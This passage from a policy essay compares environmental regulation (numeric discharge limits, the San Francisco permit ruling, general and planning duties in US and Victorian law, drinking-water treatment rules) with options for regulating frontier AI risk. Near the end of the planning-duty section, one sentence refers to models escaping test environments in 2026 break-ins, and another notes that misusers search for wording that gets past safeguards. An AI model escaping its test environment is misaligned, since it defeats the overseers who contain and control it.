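C<sub>mill</sub> = [C<sub>standard</sub> × (Q<sub>river</sub> + Q<sub>mill</sub>) − C<sub>river</sub> × Q<sub>river</sub>] / Q<sub>mill</sub>

The 9.2 is a ceiling, and a mill that averaged 9.2 would often exceed it. EPA therefore reverses the earlier calculation to get a long-term average from the ceiling. If the ceiling applies to a four-day average and the mill should stay under it 99% of the time, the long-term average must be 9.2 × exp(σ₄²/2 − 2.326σ₄), or about 4.9. EPA then multiplies that average by the same factors as before.

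| Milligrams per litre | From well-run plants | From the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term average behind the limit | 10 | 4.9 |
| Daily maximum | 31 | 15 |
| Monthly average | 15.5 | 7.5 |

The permit would contain the stricter pair. If a second mill opened on the same stretch, someone would have to divide the 9.2 milligrams between the two. For rivers that fail their standards, the Act requires states to calculate a total maximum daily load, which is the most of a pollutant the river can take. States then divide that load among the sources, which turns the ambient standard into numeric limits for individual companies.

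A recent Oregon case shows how much judgment the conversion can involve. In *Northwest Environmental Advocates v. Department of Environmental Quality*, Judge Egan (2026) explains that the city of Medford discharges treated sewage into the Rogue River, where nitrogen and phosphorus were feeding harmful algae growth. The standard for the river was a principle with no number in it. It required water good enough to support aquatic species "without detrimental changes in the resident biological communities".

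The state agency set its target concentrations at the 25th percentile of nutrient readings from waterways across Oregon and the surrounding states, which was 0.470 milligrams per litre for nitrogen and 0.040 for phosphorus. Readings from a relatively undisturbed stretch upstream suggested that a suitable ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus was six to one, so the agency raised the phosphorus target to 0.078. It then used these targets to limit the plant's summer discharges to 850 pounds of nitrogen a day and, eventually, 100 pounds of phosphorus a day, cuts of 75% and 80%.

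Northwest Environmental Advocates objected to almost every step. The group argued that the data came from too wide an area, that the 25th percentile had no scientific connection to the health of this river, and that the agency should have lowered the nitrogen target instead of raising the phosphorus one. The court upheld the limits because the agency had weighed competing expert opinions and explained its choice. The limits may still be too loose, but the group could identify the exact steps it thought were wrong, and the city knows how many pounds it may discharge.

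### What the Act achieved and what it cost

The best evidence on the Act's results comes from Keiser and Shapiro's *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality* (2019). They assembled 50 million pollution readings from 240,000 monitoring sites and modeled how US rivers connect, so they could tell which water was downstream of each sewage plant. They then compared pollution upstream and downstream of the plants, before and after the plants received federal grants.

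Pollution fell substantially, and the share of waters safe for fishing grew by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. The grants, which account for $650 billion of spending, caused part of the improvement, at a cost of about $1.5 million for each mile of river made fishable for a year. Since 1972, government and industry have spent over $1 trillion on reducing water pollution, or about $100 per person per year. But Keiser and Shapiro report that more than half of US river and stream miles still violate pollution standards.

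Whether the money was well spent is disputed. House prices near the cleaner rivers rose by less than the grants cost. Keiser and Shapiro's *US Water Pollution Regulation over the Past Half Century* (2019) reviews the wider research and finds that most recent estimates also put the benefits of cleaner rivers and lakes below the costs. But Keiser and Shapiro warn that these studies may leave out several important kinds of benefit. House prices, for instance, are unlikely to reflect the gain to an angler who lives a hundred miles away, or a reduction in a toxin that buyers don't know about. The review finds a better return on spending to clean up drinking water.

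This research is weaker evidence about numeric limits than it may appear, because it most directly measures the effect of grants for equipment at city sewage plants. The technology-based limits applied to whole industries nationwide, so researchers have no obvious group of similar, unregulated factories for comparison. Water got cleaner while numeric limits were in force, but it is hard to say how much the limits contributed.

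Many rivers still fail their standards partly because the permits don't cover much of the pollution. Rain washes fertilizer and manure off fields along thousands of small paths, and the Act exempts farm stormwater and water draining from irrigated fields from its permit system, though large feedlots can need permits. A state can include the farms' share when it calculates a river's total load, but no federal permit makes a farmer keep to it. Programmes for farm runoff rely mostly on voluntary measures and subsidies. Cities do need permits for rainwater that runs through their drains, but these often require practices instead of numeric limits because regulators find such limits hard to set for storms.

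### San Francisco's sewage

As a backstop to the discharge limits, some permit writers also forbade the permit holder to cause or contribute to a violation of the water quality standards. This condition again made the ambient standard a duty on a single discharger, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that EPA had no authority to impose it.

San Francisco's Oceanside plant serves about 250,000 people and treats sewage and stormwater from 250 miles of shared sewers. In heavy rain the system can overflow and release untreated sewage into the Pacific. In 2019 EPA renewed the plant's permit with two new conditions. One prohibited any discharge that would contribute to a violation of a water quality standard, and the other prohibited the plant from creating "pollution, contamination, or nuisance" as California law defines it. Justice Alito called these "end-result" requirements because they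 made the city responsible for the quality of the ocean water without specifying what it had to do.

The city first argued that EPA may impose only limits on the discharge itself. Eight of the nine justices rejected that argument, so the many permit conditions that contain no number, such as a requirement to follow specified best practices, survive. Robin Kundis Craig, a law professor interviewed for E&E News' *Supreme Court orders EPA to retool water permits*, noted that the opinion could have gone further against the agency.

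The city's narrower argument, that EPA cannot make compliance depend on the state of the receiving water, won by five votes to four. Much of the disagreement concerned the word "limitation". Alito held that a limitation is a restriction imposed from outside, whereas a city told only to achieve a result has to devise its own restrictions. He gave the example of a school principal who asks teachers to implement a state's mathematics standards and finds that they have merely told the pupils to pass the test. Barrett answered that people routinely set limits by result, as when an airline limits the weight of a suitcase without telling passengers what to pack.

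On this point Barrett has the better argument in ordinary English. A discharge limit of 31 milligrams per litre also leaves the mill to work out how to meet it. But the airline example leaves out the majority's concern about control. A passenger can weigh a suitcase before leaving home, and nobody else can put anything in it. A city shares its water with other dischargers, and it may take months to gather the data that show a drop in quality, while penalties build up daily. In a separate suit over San Francisco's other plant, the penalties sought came to $10 billion.

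Alito also argued that end-result conditions would make the permit shield worthless, since a city could follow every specific instruction in its permit and still face ruinous penalties. He added that the Act has no method for dividing blame among several dischargers on the same river, an omission he thought inexplicable if Congress had meant to keep this kind of liability. Barrett replied that courts could strike down unfair conditions case by case. San Francisco was the only significant discharger at its ocean outfall, so the problem of the ten mills did not arise there.

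Barrett's most practical objection was that EPA had used the broad condition partly because it did not know enough to write a specific one. The city had not updated its long-term plan for sewer overflows since 1991. Alito answered that the agency has the expertise to decide what a plant should do and can refuse a permit until the plant supplies the necessary information. Barrett pointed out that refusing a permit could mean shutting down a city's sewers.

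### What has followed

In April 2025 the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, struck the two conditions from the Oceanside permit and sent it back to EPA. The Bloomberg Law commentary *Supreme Court Misses the Reality of EPA Clean Water Act Permits* predicted that the direct effect on other permits would be to delete a few lines. The more serious risk it described was that permits might become less protective, because agencies cannot write sufficiently specific conditions for every discharger.

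Medford's renewed permit, for example, dropped the "cause or contribute" clause that its old permit had contained. Northwest Environmental Advocates argued that this broke a rule against weakening permits on renewal. Egan rejected the argument in April 2026 because, after the Supreme Court's ruling, the clause did not belong in the permit. Stoel Rives, the firm that represented the city, concluded in *Oregon Court of Appeals Confirms Removal of Receiving Water Limits* that permits regulate discharges, not bodies of water. Although Medford's new permit lacks the vague clause, it has two strict numeric limits that the public did not have before. A permit that dropped the clause without adding any limits would support the critics' argument.

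California has moved more slowly. San Francisco Baykeeper, a nonprofit, sued the cities of Sunnyvale and Mountain View over bacteria in the water from their storm drains, and the cities argued that the Supreme Court had voided the end-result clauses in their permits. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Cities Denied Reconsideration in Water Pollution Suit* (2025), Judge Edward Davila held that the cities could not challenge a permit's validity in a suit to enforce it. The clauses therefore remain enforceable in that court until an agency removes them or a higher court intervenes. Allen Matkins, a law firm that advises dischargers, complains in *Did CCSF Actually Change Anything?* (2026) that this approach leaves the Supreme Court's decision with little practical force.

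In March 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued its judgment after trial in *San Francisco Baykeeper v. City of Sunnyvale* (2026). Davila found that the cities had violated a different condition, which required them to "effectively prohibit" anything other than stormwater from entering their drains. He read this to mean that a city must take reasonable steps and also come close to avoiding water quality violations. The cities had probably taken the steps, but bacteria levels had stayed far above the standards, so he found a violation on every day since 17 January 2019.

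Baykeeper argued that sewage was leaking from cracked pipes into the storm drains. Davila thought this was unlikely to be a material source of the bacteria, although tests pointed to some human source. The origin didn't matter for proving the violation, because the permit covers whatever comes out of the drains, but it matters a great deal for deciding what the cities should do. A duty defined by its result can therefore be easy to break even when no one is sure what to repair. Davila imposed no civil penalties and postponed deciding whether to issue an injunction.

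### A duty not to cause a catastrophe

A lawmaker could write a similar duty for AI, providing that a frontier developer shall not cause or contribute to a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk already contains much of the wording. If lawmakers turned that definition into a prohibition, the developer, like San Francisco, would be responsible for conditions outside its own premises.

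The Supreme Court interpreted one clause of the Clean Water Act, and its ruling would not stop Congress from imposing such a duty on AI companies. But the Court's reasons are worth testing against AI, and the problem of dividing responsibility among several contributors applies almost unchanged. Suppose an attacker uses one company's model to choose a target, a second company's model to write the malicious code and a freely downloadable model to run the attack. After the harm was done, a court would have to decide which models contributed and by how much.

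Penalizing harm only after it happens is a worse problem for AI than for water. The cities around San Francisco Bay can exceed a bacteria standard, pay a penalty and improve the next year. A developer whose model helps to kill thousands of people cannot undo the deaths, and the damages might exceed the company's assets. The threat of liability would still give developers a reason to be careful, but a weaker one if they expect to be unable to pay the full damages.

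Barrett's defence of end-result conditions also applies less well to AI than to sewage. In the permits Barrett was defending, numeric limits controlled most of the pollution, and the broad condition covered whatever they missed. Frontier AI law has no numeric limits on danger, so a bare duty not to cause a catastrophe would resemble the 1965 law more than San Francisco's permit.

However, an AI regulator that can't yet specify the right precautions has a better excuse than EPA had for setting the required result and leaving the method to the company. Alito could tell EPA to use its expertise and withhold the permit, but Schuett and colleagues assume that AI regulators know less than developers do, and developers in the United States generally need no permit to train a model. These differences support an end-result duty as a backstop while regulators learn to write something more specific,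 but they give no reason to expect it to prevent the first disaster.

Regulators might instead try to derive a limit, as EPA does. Koessler and colleagues propose a method for AI that closely resembles the calculation that starts from the river. It begins with a tolerable level of risk and works back to a level of capability. But the river calculation depends on the conservation of mass, which means that every milligram that leaves the pipe enters the river. Whether a model's answer leads to an attack depends on the attacker's skill, materials, luck and opponents, and no equation links the two as reliably.

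The calculation that starts from well-run plants avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require an estimate of the harm a discharge does. It requires a population of similar plants, all measured in the same way, some of which everyone accepts as well run. EPA can assume a CV of 0.6 for a plant with hardly any samples because it has seen the records of many others. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, whose models differ from one another and from the models the same developers made a few months earlier. It also has no agreed group of safe models whose performance could serve as the benchmark.

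The shortage of data alone would make a limit very uncertain. Suppose a regulator had five readings instead of hundreds, with the same average of 10 and the same spread as in the mill example. Five readings are too few to estimate the true spread well, so even if the average were exactly right, the 95% confidence range for the daily maximum would run from about 20 to about 114. The regulator could choose a limit in that range, but a company that exceeded it might be careless or typical.

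More testing would narrow the range only if a model's test results varied the way a mill's readings do. A mill's discharge varies with the weather and the machinery, whereas people who misuse a model deliberately search for a request that gets past its safeguards, and can repeat it once they find it. A model that gave usable weapons help in 1 of 10,000 ordinary test requests might give it every time to someone who had found the right wording.

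## How general duties and planning duties have worked in environmental law

Lawmakers have often given companies a general duty to take sensible precautions, or a duty to plan, for hazards that regulators lack the data to set a limit for. For example, a chemical plant that has never had a serious leak has no readings to base a limit on. Regulators can enforce both kinds of duty, but the evidence that either reduces harm is patchy.

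### The general duty clause

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Six years later Congress added a general duty clause for hazardous chemicals to the US Clean Air Act, as section 112(r)(1). The clause, as quoted in EPA's *The General Duty Clause* (1999), requires the owner of a site that handles extremely hazardous substances to identify the hazards of an accidental release, using appropriate techniques. The owner must also design and maintain a safe facility, taking the steps necessary to prevent releases, and minimize the consequences of any that occur.

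The general duty clause contains no numbers, not even a threshold for when it applies. EPA's *Which chemicals are covered by the general duty provisions?* explains that no list defines which substances are covered, and EPA (2013) adds that the duty applies to any amount of them. By contrast, EPA's *Chemical Accident Prevention Enforcement* states that the agency's Risk Management Program, which requires a written plan for preventing accidents, applies only to sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain chemicals. A company can avoid the planning rule by reducing its stock to just below that quantity, but the general duty still applies.

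The word "safe" gives inspectors little guidance, so the clause imposes its duty to the same extent as the general duty that US employers owe their workers. To prove a breach of that older duty, the government generally has to show that the employer or its industry recognized the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. EPA builds its chemical cases in a similar way, by comparing a site with the codes that engineering and trade bodies publish and with the practice of similar sites. If the industry's code calls for a gas alarm and a site has none, its owner will struggle to argue that a leak was unforeseeable.

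A general duty can account for a facility's particular hazards in a way that a more specific rule can't. In one of EPA's examples, a facility installed water sprinklers in storage areas containing chemicals that react dangerously with water. In EPA's view, the general duty clause required a fire suppression system compatible with those chemicals. A rule requiring sprinklers in every chemical storage area would have forced the facility to install the wrong system.

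Under the General Duty Clause, EPA can order a company to remove an imminent danger, impose a penalty or ask a court for an injunction (EPA, *General Duty Clause Enforcement Process and Authorities*). It uses the clause fairly regularly, often against food and cold-storage plants that refrigerate with ammonia but hold less than the 10,000 pounds that would bring them under the Risk Management Program. Most of these cases settle, so judges have said little about what makes a facility safe. The lack of rulings matters less for ammonia refrigeration than it would for a new technology, because engineers have had more than a century to learn how the equipment fails.

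### Victoria's duty to minimise risk

The Australian state of Victoria has put a general duty at the centre of its environmental law. Since 1 July 2021, anyone whose activity may create a risk of harm from pollution or waste has had to minimise that risk "so far as reasonably practicable". The maximum penalty for a company is about A$2 million, or A$4 million for an aggravated breach, according to *The Victorian "general environmental duty"*, a review of the cases so far by the law firm Ashurst.

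*Reasonably practicable*, guidance from the state regulator EPA Victoria, lists what a company must consider: how likely the harm is, how bad it could be, what the company knows or ought to know about the risk and the ways of reducing it, whether those ways are available and suitable, and what they cost. The test resembles the one in British nuclear regulation but has no upper limit on the risk of death. Further standards fill in the details, and EPA Victoria describes them as ranging from binding legal instruments to advice.

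A company can breach the duty without harming anything. EPA Victoria (2025) reports that the dairy company Lactalis agreed that it had failed to manage its risks after three spills of milk waste and cleaning products into storm drains. Tests found no evidence of harm to the creek and wetlands downstream, partly because of prompt clean-ups, but the company still had to pay A$650,000 plus costs. The law firm HopgoodGanim quotes the Victorian Supreme Court's summary of the duty as "risk based, not outcome based". The duty therefore protects a careful company that has an accident, as other duties of care do but San Francisco's end-result permit conditions did not.

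A court first decided what the general environmental duty required in a contested case in July 2024, three years after the duty took effect. The owners of land beside Veolia's Hallam Road landfill wanted to build greenhouses, but couldn't get planning permission because methane was seeping from the landfill into their ground. They sued Veolia themselves. King & Wood Mallesons' *Breach of the general environmental duty* explains the court's decision.

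The judge first considered whether the landfill created a risk of harm, and called this a "deliberately undemanding test". Methane could cause an explosion in a building, and it didn't matter that the neighbours had no buildings yet. The judge then considered the measures Veolia might have taken and found three practicable: putting a final cap on two sections of the landfill, running the gas-extraction system more efficiently, and preparing and carrying out a plan to clean up the gas. A fourth, a "vent curtain" to intercept the gas, was not practicable, so Veolia had no duty to build one. In effect, the court used expert evidence to turn a broad principle into a short list of engineering work.

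Numeric gas levels published by EPA Victoria also helped. Veolia's licence required it to take all practicable measures to keep the gas below those levels, and the court found that it had breached this condition too. Gas above the levels showed that something was wrong, and the principle then determined which repairs the company had to make. A court applying a general duty to an AI developer would have no published danger level to start from.

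The neighbours won orders for remedial work but no damages. Their trial also exposed a weakness in duties that depend on what a company knew. According to Endeavour Hills Star Journal's *Veolia engaged in serious trial misconduct*, the judge found that Veolia had breached its obligation to disclose evidence by supplying out-of-date data. EPA Victoria brought its own case about the site, and its *Supreme Court orders $1 million for landfill breaches* (2025) reports that Veolia agreed in November 2025 to put A$1 million towards community projects.

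Victoria's general duty includes a planning duty, which a business breaches if it does not use and maintain systems to identify, assess and control its risks. EPA Victoria's *Pacific Metals Group MST1 Pty Ltd* records that a metal recycler was charged with this breach after a fire at its site in January 2024. The fire started in an excavator parked in a waste pile 50 metres long and burned for two days. The company pleaded guilty and was fined A$45,000 (EPA Victoria's *Big fire, big fine*, 2026), which may not deter a larger business.

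Because the duty is broad, the regulator can apply it to new problems without waiting for a new statute. EPA Victoria's *Our priorities* includes inspections of major emitters to reduce greenhouse gases and improve compliance with the duty. But the duty doesn't let the regulator impose any requirement it chooses. King & Wood Mallesons' *VCAT clarifies the scope of EPA Victoria's powers and functions* describes a tribunal ruling that EPA Victoria may not add licence conditions for a company with a poor record unless they are reasonably practicable and reduce the risk of harm.

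Companies still have few rulings to guide them. Ashurst notes that many cases settle or end in agreed orders. It also notes that the Supreme Court has cautioned against using older workplace safety cases to interpret the duty, although lawmakers modelled the duty on workplace law. The cases show that a regulator or a neighbour can enforce a broad duty against a large company, but they can't show whether Victoria has less pollution than it would have had under narrower rules.

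### When to require a plan

A general duty lets a company decide how to look for danger, while a planning duty prescribes how it must look. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer explain when planning duties are likely to work better than the alternatives. They divide a company's activity into planning, acting and output. A rule requiring a filter regulates the acting stage, a discharge limit regulates the output, and what they call management-based regulation requires the company to plan.

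Their choice among the three depends on whether the government can cheaply measure the output, or something closely correlated with it. It also depends on whether the firms resemble one another and change little over time.

| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is easy to measure** | Required technology or a limit on output | A limit on output |
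| **Output is hard to measure** | Required technology | A duty to plan |

Chemical accidents belong in the bottom right-hand corner. No laboratory test can show that a company stores its chemicals safely, and accidents are too rare for yearly counts to show it either. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, the US workplace rule on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 facilities. These ranged from oil refineries to sewage works, so no single list of equipment would have suited them all.

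A planning duty works only if the firm has a reason to plan honestly. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a firm that sees a 10% chance that a study of its plant will reveal a way to save $1 million, and a 90% chance that it will find nothing. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so the firm will do it voluntarily if it costs less than that. If it costs more, the government can require the study and then leave the firm alone, because the firm will adopt any saving it finds.

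Now add a 10% chance that the study will reveal a hazard that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix:

expected value of the study = 0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

The firm is now better off not looking for hazards. If the study itself costs $50,000 (an invented figure), the expected penalty for skipping it has to exceed $150,000. If inspectors catch only one in five of the firms that skip it, the fine has to exceed $750,000. A firm that does look has a reason to leave the expensive hazard out of its plan, so the regulator has to judge the quality of the planning as well as check that the firm carries out the plan. Coglianese and Lazer think this demanding case is probably the most common one.

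### What planning laws have achieved

Massachusetts chose the least demanding version. Under its Toxics Use Reduction Act, a firm that uses large quantities of toxic chemicals must trace them through its plant, study ways to use less and have a state-authorized planner certify the plan. The firm doesn't have to carry out the plan, but in one survey about 80% of plants reported completing at least some of the projects they had identified. The state reported that toxic chemical use fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999 and attributed part of the drop to the law. But many New England states without a comparable law also cut their toxic emissions faster than the national average.

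Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, did a more careful study using data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants. Fourteen states had adopted planning laws of this kind, and Bennear compared plants subject to a planning law with those that were not. The study looked at changes in pollution rather than levels, because states that adopted the laws already had lower releases beforehand. The plants with a planning duty had larger falls in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released, and were more likely to change their processes to create less waste.

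This is the best evidence that a duty to plan can reduce pollution even when the law sets no limit, but it has weaknesses. Plants report their own releases to the federal inventory that Bennear used. A total in pounds also counts a mild irritant the same as a potent carcinogen, so a plant could reduce its total without becoming much safer. The benefit may not last, since a plant will probably start with the cheapest projects, leaving fewer for later plans to find.

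Later work on pollution-prevention programmes, many of them voluntary, supports the general idea but shows why the effects are hard to measure. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* estimates the effect on individual facilities from differences in when states adopted their programmes and what each programme contained. Programmes that made prevention cheaper reduced releases, while those that strengthened monitoring could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports. If inspectors start checking a plant that has been under-reporting, its reported releases may rise even though its pollution stays the same.

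Food safety law provides a second test of planning duties. From the late 1990s, US regulators required meat, poultry and fish processors to find the points where food could become contaminated, set a limit at each point and record whether they kept to it. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, mostly because the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. Yet the amount of meat and poultry carrying *Salmonella* had fallen by 10% to 60%, depending on the product.

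Those results look contradictory, but bad paperwork can coexist with better hygiene, and the planning duty wasn't working alone. The department had also set numeric limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the plans. (A federal appeals court rejected the *Salmonella* limit in 2001, partly because it counted bacteria that were already on the meat when it reached the plant.)

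The evidence for chemical accidents is even weaker. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the workplace planning rule dates only from 1992 and EPA's from 1996. This makes the lesson harder to apply to AI. The best evidence for planning duties comes from hazards that researchers can measure, such as toxic waste and bacteria, and regulators could have set numeric limits for many of these. There is much less to measure for rare disasters, where the theory most strongly favours a plan.

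Coglianese and Nash concluded that management-based strategies should be used more, but that their results were unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection. Coglianese has since proposed giving them a much larger role in regulating AI.

### Leashes for AI

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that governments should regulate AI mainly by requiring firms to manage its risks. They use "guardrail" to mean a fixed rule about how a firm must build a system or how the system must perform. A "leash" leaves the system some freedom but requires a person to oversee it.

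To write a fixed rule, a regulator has to generalize about a fairly stable class of products that fail for known reasons. AI systems differ in their purpose, design and training data, they change quickly, and the firms that build them know more about them than the government does. A fixed rule can therefore miss its target. For example, if a regulator bans the use of race in a hiring model, the model may still discriminate by learning from postcodes, and the ban may stop the developer from detecting the discrimination.

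Under their alternative, a firm would document what its system is for, identify how it could fail, test it, act on the results and repeat the process. Regulators could require adversarial testing and outside audits and, for the riskiest systems, could require their approval of the firm's plan. Coglianese and Crum apply this to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing the road at night. The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not work out what it had detected. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night.

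They accept fixed rules in some cases. An AI braking system could take the same test as any other braking system, and a regulator might require chatbots to refer people who ask about self-harm to a crisis line. But they object to making such rules the main form of regulation, particularly for general-purpose models, where a uniform performance test is harder to write.

For frontier AI, the measurement condition favours their proposal because regulators hope there will never be any catastrophes to measure, as with major chemical accidents. But Coglianese and Lazer note that their framework can apply to each part of a problem separately. If a regulator can measure how quickly a developer can stop a model, it can set a limit for that and require planning for the rest.

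The condition that firms differ fits frontier AI less well. Much of the variety that Coglianese and Crum describe comes from AI as a whole, including social media feeds, cancer screening and hiring software. Frontier safety law covers a small number of companies that train broadly similar models, and most of it concerns a short list of disasters. These companies have far more in common than an oil refinery and a sewage works do. But they change over time, which Coglianese and Lazer's framework also counts as a difference. A rule about equipment could suit every developer this year and none next year, unless an agency could revise it quickly.

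Planning alone worked in Massachusetts because firms pay for their chemicals, so a plan that reduces waste often saves them money. A frontier AI developer has less incentive to act on a dangerous capability it finds, because it may have to delay a product while its rivals carry on. The government therefore probably has to enforce both the duty to plan and the plan itself. SB 53 requires developers to follow the plans they write, which the Massachusetts law does not.

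### A complete plan and an unsafe plant

Critics of planning duties object that a plan can be complete while the plant remains dangerous. The facility with the wrong sprinklers could have had a full accident plan that listed its fire suppression system and the date it was installed. An inspector who checked the equipment against the plan would have found that they matched.

Regulators are good at enforcing planning duties when they only have to check whether a company took a required step. In February 2026 a court in New South Wales imposed a A$157,500 penalty on a coal mine for failing to test its pollution response plan, the first such penalty in the state according to *First penalty in NSW for failure to test a PIRMP* (Gill, 2026). Regulators find it harder to judge whether a plan would work. For example, US inspectors of fish processors visited each site about once a year, and on roughly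 half the visits the production line they had chosen wasn't running, so they could review only the paperwork.

Coglianese and Crum accept that firms may "go through the motions", and say that regulators or other outsiders will have to audit them. Audits help, but Veolia had received several years of audit reports recommending improvements to its gas extraction, and the system still wasn't working as well as it could when the neighbours sued. A court had to order the repair. The FRONTIER Act would leave a similar gap between a verifier's unfavourable report and a fix.

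The Clean Air Act combines planning duties with a general duty. Large chemical sites must write and follow an accident plan, but they must also maintain a safe facility, so completing the plan does not excuse dangerous sprinklers. An AI law could do the same. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test new models on an isolated machine. The developer does so but leaves working passwords for an outside network on that machine. It may have followed every step in its framework, but a regulator could still act under a general duty of care.

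The plan would also help to prove the breach. Comparing a developer with its few rivals shows little if they all omit the same precaution, but Victoria's test also considers what the company itself knew, and a developer's risk assessments and test results would be good evidence of that. However, a developer that expects a court to read its risk assessments may write less in them. Coglianese and Lazer suggest protecting whistleblowers, punishing firms that falsify data and taking some measurements independently.

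A general duty would be easiest to enforce against dangers that developers have already seen. EPA treats preventing releases from known equipment failures as part of the general duty, and after the break-ins of 2026 no developer can plausibly claim never to have heard of a model escaping a test environment. To enforce the duty against the risk of a biological attack aided by a model, a regulator would have to rely much more on expert predictions, which the developer's own experts could dispute.

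## When environmental law requires a practice instead of a number

US environmental statutes generally favour numeric limits, but some specify when a regulator may require a practice instead. Their tests depend mainly on whether anyone can measure the hazard, a question also central to Coglianese and Lazer's framework.

### Three legal tests

Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, EPA normally sets a maximum contaminant level, a numeric limit on what tap water may contain. If EPA judges that measuring a contaminant is not "economically or technologically feasible", it must specify a treatment technique instead (U.S. Code, 2021). The technique must be known to reduce the contaminant enough to satisfy the Act's other requirements, so in principle it should protect people as well as a numeric limit would.

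Section 112(h) of the Clean Air Act lets EPA set a design, equipment, work practice or operational standard for hazardous air pollutants when a numeric emission standard is not feasible to prescribe or enforce. One ground for finding this is that measuring emissions from a class of sources is "not practicable due to technological and economic limitations", as quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007).

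The loosest test is in EPA's rule for water-pollution permits, *Establishing limitations, standards, and other permit conditions* (40 CFR 122.44(k)). It lists four grounds for requiring "best management practices", such as covering a waste heap so that rain can't wash it into a river. One ground is that numeric limits are infeasible. Two others cover stormwater and toxic substances from a plant's secondary activities. The fourth allows any practice reasonably necessary to achieve the numeric limits or the purposes of the Clean Water Act, so a permit writer can require practices alongside a numeric limit without showing that the limit is infeasible.

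### What courts have made of the tests

The air test exists partly because of asbestos. In 1971 EPA proposed to ban all visible asbestos emissions from demolition sites, then concluded that crews could hardly demolish a building without creating some. So it required crews to wet crumbly asbestos and remove it before demolition. The government prosecuted a Detroit demolition company for ignoring these steps. The company argued that the law made it a crime to violate an "emission standard", and that the required steps were not an emission standard.

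In *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company by five votes to four. The majority held that an emission standard was a quantitative limit, and that EPA could not make a work practice an emission standard by calling it one. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that asbestos emissions could not be measured numerically, so the majority's reading meant that Congress had ordered EPA to do the impossible. By the time of the ruling, Congress had explicitly authorized EPA to set work practices, although a Senate committee wanted this power used only "in a very few limited cases". EPA reinstated the asbestos practices in 1984. A legislature that authorizes only numeric limits can therefore leave a regulator with no enforceable rule for a hazard it cannot measure.

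EPA has also cited the difficulty of setting numeric limits as a reason not to regulate. In 1973 it exempted several kinds of runoff from water permits, including that from forestry, many farms and most storm sewers. It argued that a limit had to be "a precise number" to be effective, and that nobody could set one for water whose volume and contents depended on the rain. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Costle* (1977), the D.C. Circuit rejected the exemptions. It held that where numeric limits were infeasible, a permit could restrict harmful practices, or require only monitoring and reporting if the extent of the problem was unknown.

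EPA also objected to the workload, since there might be more than 300,000 forestry sources and about 100,000 storm sewers. The court answered that one general permit could cover a whole class of dischargers. It preferred even a broad permit to an exemption because officials must reconsider a permit at least every five years, whereas an exempted problem "drops out of sight". The ruling did not settle the political dispute, and Congress later wrote exemptions for much farm runoff into the Act itself.

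In *Sierra Club*, the D.C. Circuit did not accept that a numeric limit was infeasible. EPA had required many ceramics kilns to burn clean fuels instead of limiting their emissions, because it lacked the data to calculate a limit. The court found this unlawful because EPA had not shown that measuring the emissions was impracticable. The kilns already burned clean fuels, so the requirement would not have changed their emissions.

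A court reached the opposite result in a case about lead in drinking water. According to ELR's *American Water Works Ass'n v. EPA* (1994), a summary of the decision, the court let EPA set a treatment technique for lead even though water systems could measure lead at reasonable cost. It accepted EPA's broader reading of "feasible", under which the agency could consider that no single national limit would suit every system. That reading stretches a definition that refers only to ascertaining the level of a contaminant. But it makes practical sense, because a water system has far less control over lead at the tap than a kiln operator has over what leaves the kiln. Much of the lead in tap water comes from pipes and solder, including plumbing inside customers' homes.

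### From an infection risk to a chlorine reading

Germs in drinking water are a clearer case for a treatment technique. *Giardia lamblia* is a parasite that causes diarrhoea and survives in rivers as a tough cyst. The health goal of EPA's 1989 rule for water from rivers and lakes was less than one waterborne microbial illness per 10,000 people per year, according to *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (1994), the agency's proposal to strengthen that rule.

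Converting this goal into a concentration requires an estimate of how infectious the parasite is. A widely used model puts the chance of infection at about 2% for each *Giardia* cyst swallowed. For someone who drinks 2 litres a day, and counting every infection as an illness:

tolerable daily risk = 0.0001 / 365 ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>−7</sup>

tolerable cysts per litre = 2.7 × 10<sup>−7</sup> / (0.02 × 2) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>−6</sup>

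Tap water may therefore contain about 7 cysts per million litres. A laboratory would have to examine almost 150,000 litres to expect to find one. EPA concluded that routine monitoring for the germs was not feasible and required treatment instead.

Cysts are easier to count in the river, where there are more of them. If river water contains 7 cysts per 1,000 litres, treatment must remove or kill 999 of every 1,000 to reach the target. Engineers count such reductions in powers of ten, or "logs":

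required logs = log<sub>10</sub>(cysts in river water / tolerable cysts in tap water) = log<sub>10</sub>(0.007 / 0.000007) = 3

The 1989 rule requires a 99.9% (3-log) reduction in *Giardia* and a 99.99% (4-log) reduction in viruses. A single particle of a highly infectious virus, such as rotavirus, is much more likely to infect someone than a single *Giardia* cyst, so the same health goal allows fewer virus particles than cysts.

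This calculation shows how the requirement relates to the goal, but EPA did not repeat it for each river. EPA's risk estimates were very uncertain, so it chose one simple requirement that it thought would be adequate for most systems.

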